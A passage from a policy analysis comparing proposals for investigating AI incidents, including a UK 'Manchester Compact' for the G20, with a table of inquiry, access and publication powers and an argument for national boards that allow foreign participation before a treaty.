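The newest proposal comes from the British government. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the right governments would be involved from the start. "Independent checks" could mean tests before a model's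 release, investigations after an incident, or both. If Britain wants investigations, it will have to specify who carries them out.

### How the proposals compare

The table applies four tests to the main proposals. Some answers are inferences, because few of the plans cover every step of an inquiry.

| Proposal | Who can start an inquiry | Who can compel access | Who decides on publication | If a leading AI state refuses |
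|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah framework | Utah's AI office, working with the company | Nobody, though Utah could withhold exemptions | The company, which pledges in advance to publish | Little effect, since the plan covers one US state |
| US incident agency | The agency | The agency, within American jurisdiction | Probably the agency | The agency has little power over developers based there |
| SAFE | A member, by reporting an incident | Nobody | Members publish their own accounts, and SAFE publishes general lessons | Companies there could still join if their government let them |
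| Certifying organisation | National authorities | National authorities | National authorities for incidents, the organisation for certificates | Other members can restrict trade in AI products and chips |
| Scientific panel | Nobody, since it reviews research | Nobody | The panel | The panel relies on public evidence |
| Network of AI institutes | Each government, after an alert | Each government, on its own territory | Each government | The others share what they have |
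| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | The G20 usually works by consensus, so a refusal could weaken the text |

The US agency would have the strongest powers, but only within the United States. Only the certifying organisation could penalise a state that refuses to comply, by having other countries cut off trade with it. This penalty would work best on small states. Most countries depend on American models and chips, so they would hurt themselves by cutting off trade with the United States.

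### National authorities first, or an international body?

The argument for starting with national bodies is that only a government can make a company on its territory open its records. The leading developers are in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. Air accident investigation also began nationally. Britain set up an accident investigation branch in 1915, nearly three decades before the Chicago Convention, and Annex 13 still relies on national investigators. A national board could also gain experience with domestic cases before handling an international emergency.

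But a board in the developer's country might be lenient with a leading national company. National systems can also diverge quickly. Two texts produced in the United States within three months of each other already treat the same case differently. If a hacker hijacked an agent and sent it into a foreign hospital's network, a SAFE member would have to report it, but the American guidance would not primarily class it as a "control incident", because the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

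One argument for starting internationally is that a system set up by one country can be slow to win other countries' confidence. Accascina gives the example of the internet's address system, for which the United States set up a private coordinator in 1998. The transfer of oversight that gave other countries more confidence in it was not complete until 2016. States that join an AI investigation system late may also find that others have already decided what counts as an incident and who sees the evidence. An international body need not take decades to create. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

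An international team without national partners might have nothing to examine, as when the Soviet Union shut out ICAO's first KAL 007 inquiry. A new AI body would face the same refusal with less experience than ICAO had.

National boards should therefore come first, but the laws that create them should already provide for foreign participation. A law could let the board admit representatives from affected states, accept cases that other governments delegate to it and send its findings abroad. In the meantime, governments could sign notification agreements, which need much less trust than a joint investigation. However, a legislature can repeal its own law, perhaps just when a rival state asks to use it. A treaty would make repeal harder, and would be easier to negotiate once several boards had worked on a case together.
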